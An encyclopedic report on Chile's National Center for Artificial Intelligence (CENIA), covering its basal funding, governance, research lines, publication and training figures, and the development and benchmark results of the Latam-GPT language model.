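# CENIA, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, and its research community

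## How CENIA was founded, and how it is funded and governed

The National Center for Artificial Intelligence (Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA) is a non-profit research corporation in Santiago, Chile. Four Chilean universities founded it in 2021: the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile (UC), the Universidad de Chile, the Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María and the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez. Its five research lines range from deep learning for images and language to the effects of AI on society. CENIA also trains graduate students, builds AI systems for companies and public bodies, and advises the government. It leads Latam-GPT, an open language model for Latin America, and the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which scores countries each year on their progress in AI. The state research agency, ANID, pays for most of CENIA's work.

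### Basal funding

Chile spends only 0.36% of its GDP on research, according to a case study by the International Science Council. ANID (Agencia Nacional de Investigación y Desarrollo) distributes public research money. Its director, Alejandra Pizarro, said in a December 2026 radio interview that the agency awards all its funding by competition (Cooperativa, *ANID*, 2026).

Many of these competitions pay for single projects that last a few years. Basal funding, by contrast, is a long-term grant that covers a large part of a research centre's running costs, so that the centre can keep a stable staff and attract money from elsewhere. ANID's *Bases del Cuarto Concurso Nacional de Financiamiento Basal*, the rules of the 2021 competition, offered ten years of support in two five-year periods, the second dependent on an international evaluation. Each centre had to request at least 1,200 million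 pesos a year, about US$1.7 million at the exchange rate CENIA used in its bid.

The rules also limited basal money to half of a centre's operating budget. At least 20% of the whole budget had to be cash from companies, other private sources, international bodies or regional governments. Smaller state research grants and contributions in kind could count towards the rest. ANID checks these commitments every year and may suspend the grant if a centre does not meet them.

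International specialists scored each bid on the science, the team and the organisation of the centre, which counted for 70% of the final mark. A Chilean panel scored the finances and the likely economic and social value, which counted for the remaining 30%. A score below 3 out of 5 on any criterion ruled a bid out.

ANID's project record, *Chilean National Center for Artificial Intelligence Research (CENIA)* (2021), lists CENIA's grant, FB210017, under the basal instrument with the dates 2021–2025. The record does not name the competition, but the instrument and the year match the 2021 rules. CENIA's start also matches them, since it began inside a university that held the grant until the new centre could take over.

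### From university project to separate corporation

Twelve companies promised support for the bid in 2021, and the centre began work in November of that year. Progress was slow at first, according to CENIA's *Memoria Año 2022 Gestión de Investigación, Administrativa y Asuntos Económicos* (2023), an annual report that mostly describes the situation in mid-2022.

Three professionals did all the administrative work of setting up the centre. ANID did not allow any spending before the official start date, so hiring could not begin until the project was already under way. UC served as the temporary host, so recruitment and purchasing followed the university's procedures and deadlines, which did not always suit the centre or ANID's requirements. The university would give CENIA's staff only temporary contracts, and people with permanent jobs elsewhere were reluctant to leave them. By July 2022 the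 executive team had grown to ten, but most of the executive and technical staff still worked from home because ANID had taken several months to authorise renting and refitting offices at UC.

The purchase of a computer server shows the same problem. Several firms asked questions about CENIA's tender, but only one submitted an offer, and its price was above the budget, so CENIA declared the tender void. A change in the purchasing manual then let it buy using quotations, but Chilean suppliers were still too expensive. It paid a supplier in the United States on 29 July 2022, and the server had not reached Chile when the centre wrote its account.

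Under ANID's rules, a centre that planned to become a legal entity had to do so within 18 months of the approval of its funding agreement. The host university then had to hand over the equipment and unspent money. CENIA was registered as a corporation on 8 February 2022, about three months after work began, according to the *Certificado de Directorio de Persona Jurídica sin Fines de Lucro* (2026) from Chile's Registro Civil. But the CENIA report for 2022 describes independence as unfinished and expects it in November of that year. Registration was probably quick, while moving the grant, contracts and staff out of UC took longer. The report adds that the process was new to ANID and that its rules were not yet entirely clear.

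Because it is legally independent, CENIA can now employ people directly. CENIA's *Memoria Año 2024* (2025) lists the centre's separate legal status among the features that distinguish it from other Chilean research centres. The centre has kept its offices in UC's innovation building.

### What the grant was worth

CENIA asked ANID for US$11.2 million and received US$10.1 million, or 9.84% less. These amounts use the bid's exchange rate of 710.64 pesos per dollar. CENIA's report for 2022 also gives them at 945.47 pesos per dollar, the rate when the centre prepared its account.

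| | Million pesos | US$ at 710.64 | US$ at 945.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 7,957 | 11,197,077 | 8,416,016 |
| Granted | 7,174 | 10,095,407 | 7,587,972 |

ANID cut the grant by 783 million pesos. The fall of the peso also reduced what the grant could buy abroad by about a quarter, from US$10.1 million to US$7.6 million, which affected imported servers and air tickets. Salaries in pesos were exposed to inflation instead, with consumer prices in June 2022 12.5% higher than a year before.

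The grant almost certainly covers only the first five years. Over five years it averages about 1,435 million pesos a year, which is above the 1,200 million minimum set by the rules, but over ten years the average would be well below that minimum. The five-year average is about US$2.0 million a year at the first exchange rate and US$1.5 million at the second.

The largest cuts fell on two items:

- Payments to principal and associate researchers. These academics are employees of their universities, and basal money gives them an incentive on top of their salary. ANID argued that most already had stable contracts and could draw on smaller competitive grants for their research.
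- Travel within Chile and abroad. ANID assessed the bid during the coronavirus pandemic, when travel had fallen sharply.

ANID increased one budget item, highly qualified professionals, to pay for software engineers, the executive team and outreach staff. The changes moved grant money from professors with other sources of income to people the centre would have to hire itself. CENIA said that its scientific output did not suffer, but that lower budgets for master's and doctoral students had kept it from recruiting more of them.

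### Who decides

A seven-member board governs CENIA. Each of the four founding universities has one seat. The other three belong to a representative of Chilean industry, a representative of the principal investigators and the centre's director. According to the CENIA report for 2024, the board meets twice a year to review results, strategy and the budget, and it answers to the Ministry of Justice and the tax authority.

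The official register does not quite match this description. The Registro Civil certificate, issued in January 2026, lists eight board members, with Álvaro Soto as president and Marcela Peña as vice-president. But the registry had received no update since 8 February 2022, when the corporation elected this first board for five years. The list therefore shows the founding board, whose term ends in February 2027, and is weak evidence of who sits on the board today.

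The board meets only twice a year, so the director and the managers hold much of the day-to-day power. An international committee advises them each December but makes no decisions. Its five members in the 2024 report were Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University, Tania Bedrax-Weiss of Google, Jaime Moreno of IBM, Bárbara Poblete of Amazon, and René Vidal of the University of Pennsylvania and Amazon. Poblete had earlier been a principal investigator at CENIA. An internal scientific committee, with one member from each research line, runs the yearly evaluation of researchers and assesses applications to join the centre.

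ANID's rules also require the agency's approval for any change among the principal investigators, and allow it to inspect the centre and audit its accounts. The agency releases each year's money only after approving a technical report and receiving the centre's accounts.

Álvaro Soto led CENIA for its first four years. He works on machine learning, especially computer vision and language. Early in CENIA's history, he and two doctoral students had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It was on continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. He also co-founded Zippedi, a company whose robots move through shops and photograph the shelves. UC gave him an entrepreneurship prize for Zippedi as an outstanding spin-off.

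Soto is no longer director. TVN interviewed him as director on 24 December 2025 (*Álvaro Soto, director de CENIA*), but Pablo Barceló had replaced him by 30 October 2026, when *Los planes del nuevo director del Cenia* (Zecchetto, 2026) described Barceló's plans. Barceló had been a principal investigator from the start, in the research line that combines neural networks with logic, and is listed on the founding board. His plans include a network of regional centres that would share AI capacity, a "venture studio" to help create start-ups, and a new version of Latam-GPT. The basal rules require the principal investigators to agree unanimously to a change of director, and the director of an independent centre to work for it full time.

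Marcela Peña, who leads research on AI inspired by the brain, was deputy director when CENIA published its 2024 report in March 2025. Rodrigo Durán, who ran the outreach unit in 2022 when Rolando Martínez was manager, has since become general manager and still held the post in September 2026 (Ferraro, 2026, *Rodrigo Durán, gerente de Cenia*). ANID's rules make the manager of a basal centre responsible for carrying out its plan, for relations with companies and for finding new funding sources.

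### Contracts with companies

CENIA has that last duty because its basal funding is capped. It set up a technology transfer unit, which had 18 engineers by mid-2022, to turn research methods into software that companies could use. The unit first approached the twelve companies behind the bid. Nine firms signed confidentiality agreements, including the energy companies Copec and Enel, the telecommunications company Entel and the food company NotCo. By mid-2022, only Entel and Zippedi had signed project contracts. The contracts provided for service fees and, in some cases, a share of later revenue.

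CENIA's director had co-founded Zippedi, one of the centre's first two contract clients. For Zippedi, CENIA worked on building three-dimensional models of a shop from a robot's images and on automatically correcting visual faults in those images. ANID's rules bar people who work for a centre or take part in it from selling consultancy or other specialist services to that centre. This restriction does not apply to the Zippedi contract, because the company was the centre's client. The main text of the rules has no clause about researchers' companies as customers.

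CENIA signed contracts with companies more slowly than it had expected. According to CENIA's report for 2022, each agreement depended on understanding the company's culture, winning its trust and finding someone inside it to champion the project. The centre responded by offering more flexible terms on intellectual property and revenue. In the third year it signed 15 contracts with industry and worked on 21 projects with companies. In Radio Infinita's *Gerente General CENIA* (2026), Durán said that the centre opens paths for companies to benefit from AI.

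The technology transfer unit brought in about US$644,000 in that third year, from private clients and public tenders. The CENIA report for 2024 gives two different accounts of how large a share this was. Its summary calls the money 27% "of the total", while a later passage says that it represents more than 27% of the centre's basal income. The two statements imply different finances:

- If US$644,000 was 27% of all income, CENIA received about US$2.4 million that year, and about US$1.7 million of it came from sources other than these contracts.
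- If it was 27% of basal income, the ANID grant alone paid about US$2.4 million that year. Contracts then made up about 21% of the two sources together, and a smaller share once other income is added.

The first reading fits the size of the grant better. CENIA's outreach work earned at least another US$300,000 that year. If that sum is separate from the contracts, about US$1.4 million remains, close to the grant's average of US$1.5 million a year at the 2022 exchange rate. This does not prove the first reading, since ANID does not have to pay equal amounts every year. On either reading, CENIA relied on the state for most of its cash. It could still have been within the 50% cap, because the operating budget that ANID uses for its calculation can also include in-kind contributions and smaller public research grants.

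### The second five years

CENIA's first period, counted from November 2021, ended in November 2026. To obtain a second, a centre submits a new plan. The Chilean panel examines its finances and technology transfer, and the international panel examines its science and governance. The panels make a joint recommendation, without scores, and may ask for changes. ANID's technical advisory committee then reviews the case and can propose conditions. If the agency's director approves, the two sides sign a new agreement.

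It is unclear whether ANID has awarded CENIA this second period, refused it or not yet decided. The ANID project record shows no dates after 2025. Chile's budget office, DIPRES, set aside 75.9 billion pesos in the 2026 budget bill to continue funding 67 research centres, but a one-year budget does not show whether CENIA will be funded for the next five. Barceló assumes in his plans that CENIA will continue, but that is not evidence of an award either.

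A refusal would remove the centre's largest source of income. CENIA would keep its legal status. Under the basal rules, a centre whose funding ends also keeps the equipment it bought with the grant. CENIA could bid again in a later competition.

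## Research lines, partner institutes and the training of researchers

CENIA divides its research into five lines, each led by two principal investigators. Other university academics join a line as associate researchers. In its report for 2024, CENIA named 42 researchers across the five lines. Only five worked for the centre, while the other 37 were principal investigators or associates with university posts.

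| Research line | Leaders in the 2024 report | Associate researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning for vision and language | Felipe Bravo, Iván Sipirán | 8 |
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Pablo Barceló, Cristóbal Rojas | 3 |
| Brain-inspired AI | Pedro Maldonado, Marcela Peña | 6 |
| Physics-informed machine learning | Paula Aguirre, Carlos Sing-Long | 5 |
| Human-centred AI | Claudia López, Marcelo Mendoza | 5 |

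### Deep learning for vision and language

Deep learning trains neural networks, which are mathematical models with many adjustable numbers, on large sets of examples. CENIA's deep learning line works with images, video and text. According to CENIA's report for 2022, the line's open problems include learning more efficiently and applying what a model has learned to new tasks. The line also develops DashAI, open-source software that lets people train and compare AI models through a web page.

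In December 2023, researchers in this line presented a study of how large language models judge profound-sounding statements. They gave several models, including GPT-4, three kinds of sentence: everyday remarks, motivational phrases and "pseudo-profound" ones that sound deep but mean nothing. The models' ratings tended to rise and fall with people's, but every model except Tk-instruct overrated the meaningless sentences. CENIA suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer, may encourage this error.

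Another study took place in a software engineering course, where 179 students worked on 16 real projects. They wrote short progress reports, and an assistant inside the messaging service Slack used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to suggest improvements. Each week the students could fill in a survey on how usable the tool was and whether they preferred its suggestions. The surveys measured opinion, so they cannot show that the students learned more. CENIA reported that an AI assistant for software projects, developed under Andrés Neyem and Marcelo Mendoza, significantly improved learning, but gave no figures.

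### Neuro-symbolic AI

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with logic and other explicit representations of knowledge. Researchers hope that such systems will need less data, cope better with unfamiliar situations and explain their decisions. Much of the work in this research line is mathematical.

One of its papers from December 2023 concerns the Weisfeiler–Leman test, a procedure for telling two graphs apart. A graph is a set of points with connections between them. The test labels each point, then updates the labels over several rounds using the labels of other points. If the two graphs end up with different collections of labels, they cannot be the same. Many neural networks that process graphs work in a similar way, so the test's limits also limit what those networks can distinguish.

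The paper applies the test to clouds of points in space, such as the atoms of a molecule. Two clouds count as the same if some combination of moving, rotating and reflecting makes one match the other. The paper shows that three rounds of the test can separate any two different clouds in *d* dimensions if the test labels groups of *d* − 1 points instead of single points. In three dimensions, these groups are pairs.

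Researchers in this line also study searches with several goals, such as finding a route that is both fast and cheap. One route "dominates" another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. A search program can discard any dominated route, but finding these routes takes a great many comparisons. In August 2023 the researchers presented a method that makes these checks more efficient and postpones some until they are needed. CENIA called the method highly effective but did not say how much time it saved.

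### Brain-inspired AI

Neuroscientists, psychologists and AI researchers work together in this line. They aim to learn how brains work and use that knowledge to design better AI, but much of the line's published work is about human health and development.

Hearing loss in old age is a risk factor for cognitive decline, and doctors usually measure it with an audiogram, which records the quietest sounds a person can hear. A February 2024 study found that audiogram results were a poor guide to dementia risk in people with normal hearing or mild hearing loss. It proposed damage to the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that turns sound into nerve signals, as an earlier warning sign.

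Another study, published in May 2024, found that a brief programme of tablet activities improved the language and communication of toddlers and preschool children. CENIA's account does not include the size of the improvement. The centre already had plans for this kind of tool, and in its report for 2022 it said it hoped to help 2,000 preschool children from poorer families with language and early reading within two years.

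A July 2024 paper compared the small circuits of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, with current AI models and found differences in structure, learning and energy use. It argued for systems whose parts learn from local signals instead of one overall objective.

### Physics-informed machine learning

Engineers often describe heat, fluids and other physical systems with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes in space to how it changes in time. A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, learns to solve such an equation. Training penalizes the network both for failing to match the data and for violating the equation, so it can work with fewer measurements than a network that learns from data alone.

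Ordinary PINNs have difficulty with complicated shapes because they receive only the coordinates of each point. Two points on a coil, for example, may be close in space but far apart along the wire. Δ-PINNs, which the line published in January 2024, instead describe each point using patterns calculated from the object's shape, similar to the ways the object would naturally vibrate. CENIA reported that the method gives more accurate and efficient solutions on such shapes.

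Researchers in this line have also studied wildfires that reach the edges of towns. They examined seven fires in central Chile using field surveys, satellite and drone images, and mapping software. They built a dataset of damaged and undamaged homes with 16 variables, including the homes' physical features, their spacing and the firefighting resources available. Aguirre also leads a project with the German Aerospace Center on using AI and satellite images to predict natural disasters and warn of them early.

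### Human-centred AI

The fifth line studies how AI affects people and how to make its use fair, safe and transparent. Its topics include education, misinformation and public services. It also began work on a public register of the algorithms the Chilean state uses.

In March 2024 CENIA published Botcheck, a method for detecting bots (automated accounts that imitate people) on Spanish-language Twitter. It outperformed other leading methods when researchers tested it on a very large set of labeled accounts, though CENIA's summary gives no accuracy figures. The result may not hold for newer bots, because language models have made it much easier for them to write like people.

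A May 2024 study examined how people experience public services that use algorithms, including their informal theories of how the systems work, how much they trust those systems and how they adapt their behaviour.

### Work on AI safety

CENIA does little research on the safety or alignment of advanced AI, which aims to ensure that very capable systems do what people intend and stay under human control. In its report for 2024, CENIA described 30 papers from its five research lines, and none is mainly about this subject. The study of profound-sounding statements comes closest, because it found a fault that a common alignment method may cause. The centre published 64 other papers that year, some of which may be about safety.

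The human-centred line studies harms from AI, mainly those that come from how people and institutions use it. This emphasis matches the view of CENIA's general manager, Rodrigo Durán, who said in September 2026 that AI is not a risk in itself and that the danger lies in irresponsible use, as Ferraro reported.

### How much CENIA publishes

CENIA reported 94 indexed publications (those listed in recognised academic databases) in its third year, roughly August 2023 to July 2024. This was more than twice the target of 44. It was also 50% more than the year before, which implies about 63 publications in the second year.

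ANID's fact sheet *Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial, CENIA* (2024) lists "more than 137" publications in three years, although CENIA's own figures add up to about 157 for the second and third years alone. The sheet also lists 12 technology transfer contracts over the three years, while CENIA counted 15 contracts with industry in the third year. The sheet is dated December 2024, but ANID probably used older figures or a narrower definition.

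CENIA is also inconsistent about how many of its papers appeared at top conferences. According to the summary of its 2024 report, more than half of its 94 publications were at conferences in the two highest categories. According to the main text, more than half of its 53 conference appearances were. If the main text is right, the number of top conference papers could be as low as 27, or 29% of all publications. The average impact factor of the journals rose from 2.1 to 3, but impact factor measures how often researchers cite a journal's articles overall and is a poor guide to any single paper.

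The way research centres count papers matters even more. When an associate researcher publishes a paper, the author can list both a university and CENIA as affiliations, and each institution can then count the paper in full. This is normal practice, but it has two consequences:

- Adding the totals of several institutions counts some papers more than once. If a paper has one author each from UC, CENIA and another institute, it can appear in three totals. Some analysts avoid this by giving each institution a third of the paper.
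- A centre's total can rise when it recruits a productive professor, even if that professor writes no more than before.

CENIA's 94 publications are the output of its whole network, and they do not show how much of that research would have happened without the centre. Grants, students, computers and collaborations may have helped with many of the papers, but university salaries also paid for much of the work.

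In its report for 2022, CENIA said that its researchers produce more than 90% of Chile's AI research. It said that citation and publication numbers supported this, but it showed no calculation and did not define AI research. Checking the claim would require a list of all AI papers with a Chilean author and a count of those written by CENIA's researchers.

The figure is hard to believe. CENIA's report named 46 researchers, who would have had to produce nine-tenths of the country's AI research, with everyone else at Chile's universities, research institutes and companies producing the rest. Even if the claim were true, it would mainly describe work that these academics did at their universities, some of it before CENIA existed.

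### IMFD and other research bodies

The Millennium Institute for Foundational Research on Data (IMFD) is the Chilean institute whose work overlaps most clearly with CENIA's. It started in 2018 under the Millennium Science Initiative, a state programme that funds research centres through competitions and is now part of ANID. UC and the Universidad de Chile are its main hosts. Its first director was Marcelo Arenas, a database researcher at UC, and Barceló was his deputy.

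IMFD studies how to store, search and analyse data, and how to use data to understand politics and society. CENIA covers a wider range of AI research, including neuroscience and physics, and does more work for companies.

Several researchers besides Barceló have worked with both CENIA and IMFD. Mendoza led a team of four students from UC, IMFD and CENIA that won two categories of DIPROMATS, a 2024 competition to detect propaganda and the narratives behind it. Andrés Abeliuk, an associate researcher in CENIA's human-centred line, has worked with IMFD on using network analysis to study politics. These links help the institutes share students and ideas, but they also make it difficult to say which institute deserves credit for a result.

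Other Chilean centres work on related subjects:

- The Center for Mathematical Modeling at the Universidad de Chile applies mathematics to science and industry. Like CENIA, it receives basal funding.
- iHEALTH, the Millennium Institute for Intelligent Healthcare Engineering, develops technology for medicine. Denis Parra of CENIA's vision and language line works with it on AI that analyses X-rays and other scans and drafts medical reports.
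- The Millennium Nucleus on the Futures of AI (FAIR) studies AI from a social perspective. A nucleus is a smaller type of centre within the programme that funds IMFD.
- Inria Chile, the local branch of France's national institute for computer science, runs a Franco-Chilean AI centre.

CENIA also helps bring foreign researchers to Chile. It had a leading part in organising the 2024 SIGMOD/PODS conference on databases, which drew more than 800 people and took place in Latin America for the first time in over 50 years. The same year it helped run FANeSy, a workshop on neuro-symbolic AI with 250 participants.

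### From student to researcher

Chilean education rules do not allow CENIA to grant degrees. Its students enrol at a university, usually with a CENIA researcher as their supervisor, and affiliate with the centre while they work on their thesis. In its report for 2024, CENIA gave these figures:

| Level | Affiliated students | Theses finished in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Doctoral | 57 | 7 |
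| Master's | 86 | 21 |
| Undergraduate | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 159 | 37 |

Universities can count the same students and theses as CENIA, as they can with publications. CENIA adds money, equipment and contacts. In 2022 it set out to fund master's and doctoral students at partner universities, give them access to its servers, and pay for research visits and open-access publication. It also wanted to support universities outside Santiago, and already had associates in Talca and Concepción.

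Students can present their work at CENIA's events and meet researchers from other fields. More than 40 joined its annual workshop in April 2024, and about 20 showed posters or thesis results at its anniversary event in November. Some students move into engineering. CENIA took on seven summer interns in 2024 and then hired four, who worked on projects such as a translator for Mapudungun and Rapa Nui, two of Chile's indigenous languages.

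After a doctorate, a researcher can apply for a postdoctoral post or join the centre's full-time research team under Cristián Buc. This team applies for grants, publishes papers and works on uses of AI in different industries. University academics can also move up CENIA's membership categories after a yearly evaluation. In the third year, two collaborators became "young researchers" and three young researchers became associates.

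CENIA has had trouble keeping its full-time team. Valentín Barriere left to become a professor at the Universidad de Chile, the postdoc Guillermo Puebla moved to the Universidad de Tarapacá, and another postdoc, Siphephile Ncube, took a job abroad. CENIA was most worried about replacing them, because people with doctorates in AI had many other offers and the center struggled to find strong candidates.

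Two of the three researchers who left went to universities in Chile, and Barriere remained an associate of CENIA. But the departures made the centre more dependent on academics whose main job is elsewhere. Its engineers were in a better position, with a new career plan that had four levels, each with its own salary range. CENIA planned to use the engineering team as a model, and to budget for six postdocs instead of four and five full-time researchers instead of three. It also advertised a research post to candidates outside Chile.

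### Courses and posts for women

CENIA's largest course for business leaders is GerencIA, which it started in May 2024 with the Inter-American Development Bank and SOFOFA Capital Humano, the training body of a Chilean industry federation. It taught senior executives how to use AI in management and strategic decisions. Of 840 applicants, 172 completed the ten sessions. CENIA did not report how many it admitted, so the completion rate is unknown. Some of the executives later wanted training for their own staff, which brought more work to CENIA's training unit.

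CENIA turned an earlier programme for children into a course for schoolteachers, hoping that each teacher would pass the material on to many pupils. It ran the first course with Technovation Girls Chile, a foundation that encourages girls to study technology, and selected 40 of more than 250 applicants. The two organisations also trained 40 women to teach AI to girls and held weekly AI workshops. CENIA also made *IA en Corto*, six animated films of about 90 seconds each that explain AI to children and teenagers. They received about 354,000 views.

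CENIA has also tried to hire more women. It held a women-only competition in 2023 and opened one postdoctoral post only to women in 2024. In all 29 of its recruitment processes in the third year, it promised to take gender equity into account when candidates were equally qualified. It hired 10 women and 13 men through them, including interns. Three of the ten principal investigators in the 2024 report were women.

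At first, CENIA evaluated its outreach and training mainly by counting participants, with particular attention to women, children, teenagers and people in rural areas. It did not measure whether teachers changed their lessons or girls went on to study technology. It planned to start developing better measures of impact in its fourth year.

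## Latam-GPT and the computing behind it

Latam-GPT is a large language model with 70 billion parameters. CENIA proposed it in 2023 and leads its development with partners across Latin America. President Gabriel Boric presented it on 10 February 2026, and the project released it for download on 1 June.

### Why CENIA built it

Álvaro Soto, CENIA's director at the time of the launch, argued that foreign models learn from too little Latin American data. He said that if someone used one to modernise the region's schools, its examples would probably be about George Washington (quoted in Rivero, 2026, *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities*). Spanish makes up about 4% of the content that major models process, and Portuguese about 2%, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026).

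Boric made a political case for the model, saying it would make the region "an active and sovereign player" in the economy of the future, according to AFP's *Latam-GPT* (2026). Chile's government uses "technological sovereignty" to mean relying less on foreign technology and being able to adapt AI to local data, language and needs.

A small share of the training data can still be a lot of text. For example, 4% of a 15-trillion-token training set would be 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words), twice as much text as CENIA used to train Latam-GPT. Tests of what models know are therefore better evidence than the share of training data in each language.

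In *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation*, Karmim, Pino and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Wikipedia articles into about 23,000 multiple-choice questions on the culture of 20 Latin American countries. The team, which included two researchers affiliated with CENIA, also made a similar set about Spain. Every model they tested did better on Spain, by 2 to 10 percentage points when the questions were in Spanish. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, scored 88.0% on Spain and 81.5% on Spanish-speaking Latin America.

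Easier questions about Spain may explain some of the gap. The test also included facts about regional expressions, but it did not measure whether a model can hold a conversation in Chilean or Caribbean Spanish.

Web search may not solve the problem. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared search engines with four web-searching language models on questions about events in the region. The researchers asked in English and in the local language, from the United States and from the country concerned. The language models used less local and less diverse news than the search engines. But the models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are small and old, so current ones may do better.

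### Collecting and cleaning the data

*Traspaso de Gobierno*, a handover report from Chile's science ministry (MinCiencia), describes 18 terabytes of text in Spanish, Portuguese and English. AFP and Rivero report more than eight terabytes, which may refer to a later, filtered version. The text came from public web archives, specialised collections and partner institutions. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia.

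The project had 41 formal agreements on data and technical cooperation, with another 30 in preparation. The ministry also sent more than 20 letters asking Chilean public bodies and academic institutions for data. The ministries of agriculture and education, the national tourism service and the Council for Transparency authorised CENIA to copy text from their websites automatically.

These agreements do not cover all the data. One source was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages copied without individual agreements with their owners.

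CENIA cleaned the text by removing duplicates and personal information, identifying the language, sorting by topic and country, deleting prohibited content and using simple rules to judge quality. The raw data came to about 4.5 trillion tokens. The final training set had about 297 billion, or 7%, according to a copy of the project's model card (a document that describes a model and its uses) on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

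According to the ministry's report, Spanish accounted for 46.9% of the computing as of November 2025, English for 28.5%, Portuguese for 22.1% and computer code for 2.6%. CENIA found that it had too little material on health, education, the humanities and indigenous peoples, and looked for more. Indigenous peoples, the arts and sport were still among the topics with less material.

### How CENIA trained the model

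CENIA built Latam-GPT from Llama 3.1 70B, a model that the US company Meta had already trained and released, rather than training one from scratch. An early project page, Hugging Face's *LATAM GPT*, nevertheless describes it as the first foundation model created completely within Latin America. The ministry's report lists the base model as Llama 3.3, but 3.1 appears in both the model card and the model's name.

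CENIA then used continued pre-training, in which a finished model keeps learning from new text. Omar Florez, who led this work, reported in *Latam GPT* (2026), his slides for a conference in Lima, that the first phase used 240 billion tokens of general text and the second used 60 billion tokens of higher-quality text and question-and-answer material. CENIA next used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to follow instructions by showing it examples of good answers.

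The slides list a third stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards answers people prefer. The model card for version 1.0 does not mention this stage. CENIA had set up a chat website, Copuchat, to collect conversations for both kinds of training, with users' consent.

Florez estimated the computing needed with a standard formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes an estimated 1.26 × 10²³ operations. Florez put the continued pre-training at six days on 128 H200 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and the cost at US$360,000. Training a model of the same size from scratch on two trillion tokens would have taken 39 days and cost US$1.2 million.

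Six days is almost certainly too short, because each GPU would have to perform about 1,900 trillion operations a second, roughly twice its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% of that peak, a more typical rate, the work would take about a month.

The project cost about US$550,000, according to AFP. About US$300,000 came from CENIA and US$250,000 from CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. If Florez's estimate is right, continued pre-training accounted for about two-thirds of the cost.

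CENIA once planned a larger model. Its report for 2024 mentions "100 billones" of parameters, which in Spanish means 100 trillion. That would be more than a thousand times the size of Latam-GPT, so the figure is almost certainly a mistake for 100 billion.

### What is open and what is missing

Anyone can download the model's weights (the values of its parameters) from Hugging Face. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence covers them and allows companies to use the model commercially if they follow its conditions. Running the model at full precision takes about 140 gigabytes of GPU memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

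In the model card, CENIA promised to publish a technical report, a catalogue of the data sources and the training data "soon". It is unclear whether it has since done so. Without them, outsiders cannot check how much of the text came from partners, how much came from web archives and whether it overlaps with the questions in CENIA's own tests. The project has not released the version of the model from before fine-tuning.

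CENIA reviewed 114 documented cases from the international literature and identified 22 risks relevant to language models, but the model card reports no safety test results. It leaves filters and monitoring to those who build products with the model, and warns against using it in areas such as health or justice without additional controls.

### How well it performs

The project released Latam-GPT without any benchmark scores. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher who once wrote a paper with Soto, tested it in June 2026. *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)* (Araujo, 2026) compares it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the same base model, and with two newer models less than half Latam-GPT's size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the tests were in Spanish.

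| Test | Questions | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (Latin American culture) | 104,847 | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (Latin American culture) | 500 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 11,759 | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 250 | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional reasoning) | 168 | 69.0 | 75.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 |
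| HeadQA (medical exams) | 2,742 | 51.2 | 50.4 | 21.0 | 52.0 |

The scores are percentages, except for EQ-Bench, which has its own scale from 0 to 100. Gemma's HeadQA score is worse than guessing, and Araujo attributes it to a fault in the test. Apart from that test, which Araujo repeated three times for Gemma, each result comes from a single run.

CENIA created both cultural tests. It generated the CHOCLO questions from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia, and drew the Trueque questions from Copuchat conversations. For both, Araujo used another language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference answer.

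Araujo credits the regional training data for Latam-GPT's first place on CHOCLO. But Llama without CENIA's training already beat Gemma by 6.3 points, and the training added only 1.9. Most of the lead over the newer models therefore comes from Llama, perhaps because it is larger. On Trueque, Latam-GPT answered 13 more of the 500 questions correctly than Llama did, a difference that could be due to chance.

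The losses on general tests are much larger. Araujo mainly suspects catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new material. Florez's slides describe the same danger and show accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, falling from 73% to 63%. Those figures may come from an early run. The team tried to limit the loss by making smaller adjustments to the model at each step and by mixing in science and mathematics text.

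Araujo's results suggest that these measures did not fully prevent forgetting. The results could also reflect weaker fine-tuning by CENIA, since Meta fine-tuned its Instruct model separately. Testing Latam-GPT before fine-tuning would help to separate the two explanations.

The study by Karmim and colleagues does not settle the matter because the Latam-GPT row in its results table is empty, with a note that scores would follow after the official release. The team did test PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. It scored 82.0% on Spanish-speaking Latin America, about the same as GPT-4.1-mini and slightly below the 83.9% of Mistral-medium, a general model from France.

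### Use since the launch

Latam-GPT is meant as a base for other people's applications, so downloads and products are the main signs of use. In late July 2026, Hugging Face's *LatamGPT* page listed version 1.0 as the project's only chat model, with 891 downloads, a count that normally covers the past month. This is low for a project with partners in so many countries, but few organisations have the hardware to run the model themselves. The count also excludes people who use the model through hosting companies.

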